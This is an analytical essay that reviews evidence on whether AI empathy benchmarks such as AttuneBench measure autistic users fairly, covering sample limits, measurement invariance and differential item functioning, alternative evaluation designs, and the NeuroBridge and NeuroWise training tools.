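Lubrano and colleagues call the first group "neurotypical", but they use the word to mean having no mental health diagnosis at all. The application form listed anxiety, depression, OCD and PTSD as well as autism and ADHD, so a participant whose only diagnosis was depression would not count as neurotypical. This makes the study weaker evidence that models misread neurodivergent people than it looks.

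Only five participants had a diagnosis, and the published counts imply that one of them supplied 50 of their 93 conversations. That person can't belong to the autism and ADHD group, which has only 43 conversations, so the other four must make up that group. The 0.202 figure therefore reflects one person with anxiety or depression more than all the autistic and ADHD participants together. Of the 43 conversations, 23 came from people who also had anxiety or depression, and the paper doesn't separate autism from ADHD.

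The agreement between the 11 models adds little evidence, because they all read the same conversations. One talkative participant who was hard to read would lower every model's score. Emotion tracking also scored lower when participants felt worse after the conversation (0.195) than when they felt better (0.286). If people with a diagnosis felt worse more often, their mood could explain part of the gap.

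Another possible cause is the checklist, which includes "jittery", "hostile" and "determined", but not "sad", "lonely" or "calm". A participant who felt sad had to choose something like "upset" or leave the feeling out, so a model that correctly identified sadness still had to predict which substitute the participant had chosen. Lubrano and colleagues suspect that the checklist is less suited to participants with a diagnosis.

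It's less clear that an emotion checklist would be a poor fit for autistic people in particular. Keating, Kraaijkamp and Cook (2026), in *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism*, showed 58 autistic and 59 non-autistic adults pairs of pictures chosen to evoke anger, happiness or sadness. Participants rated how similar the two pictures made them feel, without having to put their feelings into words. After accounting for alexithymia, the researchers found no difference between the groups in how distinct their emotions were. That suggests a checklist may work badly for people with alexithymia, whether or not they are autistic. AttuneBench measured autistic traits but not alexithymia, so nobody can check this in its data.

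Even if the labels were accurate, the text might offer too few clues to what the writer feels. In *Eliciting Expressions of Emotion*, autistic adults used fewer emotion words in interviews than non-autistic adults, though the words they used were appropriate. The difference was unrelated to their scores on a standard alexithymia questionnaire. If autistic people write to chatbots in the same way, a model that relies on emotion words will miss feelings that the person could have named if asked. A model that paid more attention to the situation might solve that problem, but a better checklist wouldn't.

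AttuneBench's overall score, which runs from 0 to 100, shows no such gap. It averaged 51.94 for participants without a diagnosis and 52.19 for the autism and ADHD group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Emotion tracking by this measure makes up 12% of the overall score, so a fall from 0.310 to 0.202 lowers it by 1.3 points, which other parts of the score can easily offset. For individual models, the difference ranged from 3.25 points lower to 3.91 points higher, and none of these differences was significant. With four people in the autism and ADHD group, AttuneBench can't show whether models serve autistic users as well as other users.

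### Whether a score means the same thing in both groups

A larger sample would make these averages more reliable, but researchers would also need to know that the scores mean the same thing for autistic and non-autistic users. This is measurement invariance, the property missing from the evidence on empathy questionnaires. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI models tests designed for people, uses a definition from 1993:

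F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is a person's answer, F is the distribution of answers, ξ is the quality the test is meant to measure, y is the person's level of it, and g is their group. The equation means that once we know how well understood someone felt, also knowing that they are autistic doesn't help us predict their answer.

When a single question breaks this rule, psychologists call it differential item functioning. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* (Scott, Fayers and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a question about carrying heavy objects. Men and women with the same overall physical functioning might answer it differently, in which case the question partly measures sex.

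In a hypothetical example, users answer several yes-or-no questions that together are meant to show how well a chatbot's reply met their needs. Researchers then compare autistic and non-autistic users with the same overall score.

| Overall score | Question | Non-autistic users who say yes | Autistic users who say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | "Did it understand my problem?" | 70% | 70% |
| Medium | "Did it comfort me?" | 80% | 50% |
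| High | "Did it understand my problem?" | 95% | 95% |
| High | "Did it comfort me?" | 95% | 83% |

In this example, the question about understanding works the same way for both groups, but autistic users are less likely to say that a reply comforted them, even when it met their needs equally well. If the developer counts comfort towards the total, the total will understate how well the chatbot serves autistic users.

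A difference between the groups' answers would not be enough to show that a question is unfair. Suppose 60% of non-autistic users and 40% of autistic users say that the chatbot understood their problem. If the gap disappears among users with the same overall score, the question is probably fair and the chatbot understands autistic users less often, so removing the question would hide a real fault in the chatbot.

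Researchers can test for the problem with logistic regression:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃gθ

In this equation, p is the chance of a yes, θ is the overall score, and g is 1 for autistic users and 0 for everyone else. A nonzero β₂ means that group membership shifts the answers, and a nonzero β₃ means that the size of the shift depends on the overall score. For the comfort question in the table, the shift is ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.80/0.20) = −1.39 among lower scorers and nearly the same among high scorers. The gap in percentages shrinks from 30 points to 12 only because almost everyone with a high score says yes.

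This method can detect one question that is out of line with the rest, but not a bias that all the questions share, because it compares each question with the overall score. If all but one of the questions were about comfort, autistic users who had received useful, plain replies would have low overall scores, and the analysis would match them with non-autistic users whom the chatbot had served badly. If the remaining question were a fair one about usefulness, it could then look biased in favour of autistic users. To avoid this, researchers would need a standard from outside the scale, such as whether the chatbot had correctly identified what the person was trying to do.

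The Perth Empathy Scale illustrates both the value of such tests and this limit. This self-report questionnaire avoids figurative phrases, with items such as "Just by seeing or hearing someone, I know if they are feeling sad". In *Empathy and Autism*, Brett, Preece and colleagues (2024) gave it to 239 autistic and 690 non-autistic people and found no meaningful bias in its items. The autistic group still scored much lower on cognitive empathy and on sharing positive emotions, and moderately lower on sharing negative ones. The average difference remained despite the literal wording, which counts against the idea that figurative language explains most of it. The autistic group also varied more in affective empathy, so its average on that measure describes many of its members poorly.

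But Brett and colleagues point out that the scale doesn't specify whose feelings the person is reading. Most people anyone meets are non-autistic, so if the double empathy thesis is right, autistic people could score lower on every item about recognising feelings. Testing items individually would probably miss an effect spread across all of them. The researchers suggest asking separately about empathy with autistic and non-autistic people.

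### The sample a benchmark would need

Scott and colleagues recommend at least 200 people per group for this kind of analysis. A benchmark would therefore need about 200 autistic and 200 non-autistic users, while AttuneBench had 11 users in total. Adding more conversations per user would not replace adding users, because 50 conversations with one person mostly provide information about that person. Separating the effects of autism and alexithymia would require about 200 people in each of four groups, and autistic people with little alexithymia might take longer to find.

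Paying participants would not be prohibitively expensive. AttuneBench paid a base rate of $20 an hour, and each conversation took 30 to 90 minutes to hold and label. At that rate, one conversation from each of 400 people would cost $4,000 to $12,000, plus the cost of recruitment and checking. Many people would find the labelling tedious, and even AttuneBench's paid participants mostly kept their conversations close to the minimum length. A shorter set of questions would make it easier to recruit more people but would give less detail about each reply.

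Nobody appears to have tested an AI empathy benchmark this way across neurotypes. The method is uncommon even for more obvious group differences. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, no one has systematically tested language-model benchmarks for measurement invariance across languages.

### Other ways to specify empathy

Developers have several alternatives to scoring how empathic a reply sounds. The table applies five of them to the choice between a warm reply and a practical one for the invented man who has to leave his flat. Combining the alternatives can offset some of their weaknesses.

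| Approach | How it would treat the two replies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Score understanding apart from manner | Give credit for grasping his situation, with or without a condolence | He has to confirm what he felt and needed |
| Measure fit to stated preference | Favour the kind of reply he asked for | He may ask for something that doesn't help |
| Measure results over time | Favour the reply that leaves him better off weeks later | Slow, and hard to trace to one reply |
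| Report scores by group | Show whether autistic users get a suitable reply less often | Needs many people, and averages hide individuals |
| Include autistic authors and raters | Possibly change the criteria, and so the winner | A few people can't represent everyone |

A benchmark could score understanding separately by having the chatbot write down what it thinks the man feels, what he wants and what is stopping him. He would mark this summary, then rate the style of the reply on its own. A developer could then tell whether a chatbot that does badly with autistic users has misread them or has understood them and answered in a way they dislike, two faults that need different remedies. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because people partly judge understanding by manner. A man who hates condolences may feel that anyone who offers them hasn't understood him. Questions about specific facts,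 such as which deadline he is worried about, would reduce this problem.

Stated preferences are easier to collect. AttuneBench's participants reported after the conversation whether they had mostly wanted to vent, sort out their feelings, think through options or calm down. Asking before the conversation would be better, since people may adjust their answers afterwards to fit how it went.

However, people don't always prefer what helps them. A woman might ask a chatbot every evening whether a colleague's short emails mean that he is angry with her, and always prefer the reply that says he isn't. That reply would score perfectly on preference, yet she might be just as worried the next evening. Lubrano and colleagues likewise warn that a high score on AttuneBench shows that a model predicts preferences accurately, not that it is safe for vulnerable people. A sensible compromise would be to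 let users decide how a chatbot speaks to them, including how much sympathy it offers, but not whether it agrees with them or mentions a danger. This is harder to apply to advice about masking, where an employee may reasonably prefer to fit in at work even though it exhausts them.

Measuring results over time would address this objection more directly. AttuneBench recorded only the change in mood from just before to just after a conversation, and people can feel worse after a useful conversation about a hard problem. A better experiment would randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot that acknowledges feelings first or one that goes straight to the problem. After a month, researchers could compare the volunteers' distress, how much they masked, and whether they had done what they set out to do. Comparing the effects for autistic and non-autistic volunteers would show whether a style that suits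 one group is worse for the other.

Such an experiment would be slow in a field where models change every few months. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, took part in 119 of AttuneBench's 200 conversations and was already out of date when the benchmark appeared in 2026. A month-long trial would be no quicker, but a finding about the two styles might remain useful after the models had been replaced.

Reporting scores by group is the simplest change for a benchmark that already has enough participants. Suppose that 5% of users are autistic, and that model A gives suitable replies to 80% of non-autistic users but only 50% of autistic ones, while model B does so for 77% of each group. A's average is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 50 = 78.5%, so it ranks above B, and the leaderboard doesn't show the 30-point gap. Separate scores would show that gap, and also whether a reward model that takes account of the user had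 helped the people it was meant to help.

But a benchmark can report on a group only if the group has enough members. Brett and colleagues excluded gender-diverse participants from their analysis because they made up only 2.4% of the sample. Many autistic people have no diagnosis and would end up in the comparison group, which would make any gap look smaller. A group's mean score is also a poor guide to members who differ from the average, so a benchmark should report both the mean and the share of each group that the model served badly.

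Autistic authors can spot problems that a statistical test would miss, because they can say how they understood a question. Before their study of emotion, Keating and colleagues consulted five autistic people and relatives of autistic people, then changed an instruction from "please define this emotion word" to "what does this emotion word mean?" and added breaks to reduce fatigue. These changes are small, but confusing instructions can lower scores for reasons unrelated to emotion.

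Autistic raters are probably most useful when they judge replies to their own messages, since there is little evidence that autistic people read each other especially well. A separate answer key written by a few autistic people would replace one assumed style with another. A model trained on it might give every autistic user the same blunt reply, much as models already give stereotyped advice to some users who disclose that they are autistic.

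### Teaching non-autistic people to adapt

All of these approaches test whether a chatbot adapts to its user. Two experimental tools instead use chatbots to help non-autistic people adapt to autistic people, which follows more directly from Milton's claim that the two groups misunderstand each other.

In *NeuroBridge*, a non-autistic user chats with a character who takes language literally and speaks directly. The user writes a message, and the program offers three versions, such as "Do you know how to speed up a vision model?" and "What methods can be used?" If the user picks an ambiguous version, the character asks what the user meant, and the program explains the misunderstanding. The best version is the clearest rather than the warmest, a standard most empathy benchmarks lack. Other exercises cover figures of speech, emojis and remarks that sound blunt.

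Most of the researchers identify as neurodivergent, and three autistic advisers tested the program at three stages. The advisers recommended that the character ask "Do you mean X or Y?" instead of guessing, because they handled uncertainty that way themselves. The researchers kept the word "autism" out of the instructions to the language model to avoid triggering its stereotypes.

Twelve non-autistic people from one university tried it. On average, they agreed that it had helped them recognise differences in communication (5.83 out of 7), but the study had no comparison group and didn't measure how they later treated autistic people. Some left with a worse impression. One thought the character's text comprehension was "a bit below average", and others wondered whether the program was underestimating autistic people's ability to understand simple emojis, although the advisers had said that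 such emojis can be confusing in some contexts. Involving autistic people made the character more faithful to their experience, but a single literal character could still teach users that all autistic people are like that.

Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroWise*, ran a more controlled test with 30 neurotypical adults. Each talked to Alex, a simulated autistic partner who expects pizza every Friday and is upset when the user brings home Thai food. Half used an ordinary chat window. The other half also saw a bar showing Alex's stress, suggestions for what to say, and, whenever the stress rose, an explanation of what Alex might be experiencing.

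Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with two statements that put the burden of change on autistic people. One was that most communication problems would go away if autistic people followed typical social rules. On a seven-point scale, agreement fell by 0.63 points among participants who had the extra help and rose by 0.30 among those who didn't, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Participants with the extra help also finished in a median of 8 turns, compared with 11 for the others, and Alex's final stress was about the same in both groups.

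The rise in the unhelped group suggests that practising with a simulated autistic person could make attitudes worse if nobody explains that person's behaviour. But it was a small change in 15 people, measured immediately after one conversation. Participants who had just read sympathetic explanations of Alex's behaviour could also easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for. The result shows only that an explanation can change how people assign blame, although Tang and colleagues say that it directly supports the double empathy theory. The experiment can't show whether the two sides misunderstood each other, because no autistic person took part in the conversations.

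The stress bar is itself a way of scoring empathy. A language model sorts each message into categories such as validation, pressure or offering options, and fixed rules then raise or lower Alex's stress. The program's suggestions also favour validation. Two human raters largely agreed with the bar on 63 turns of scripted conversation, but the paper doesn't report their neurotype, and it leaves involving autistic collaborators to future work. NeuroWise therefore teaches people to respond to autistic distress using rules that no autistic person is reported to have checked. The researchers could test those rules by asking autistic adults to imagine themselves in Alex's place and rate how stressed each of the same messages would make them.
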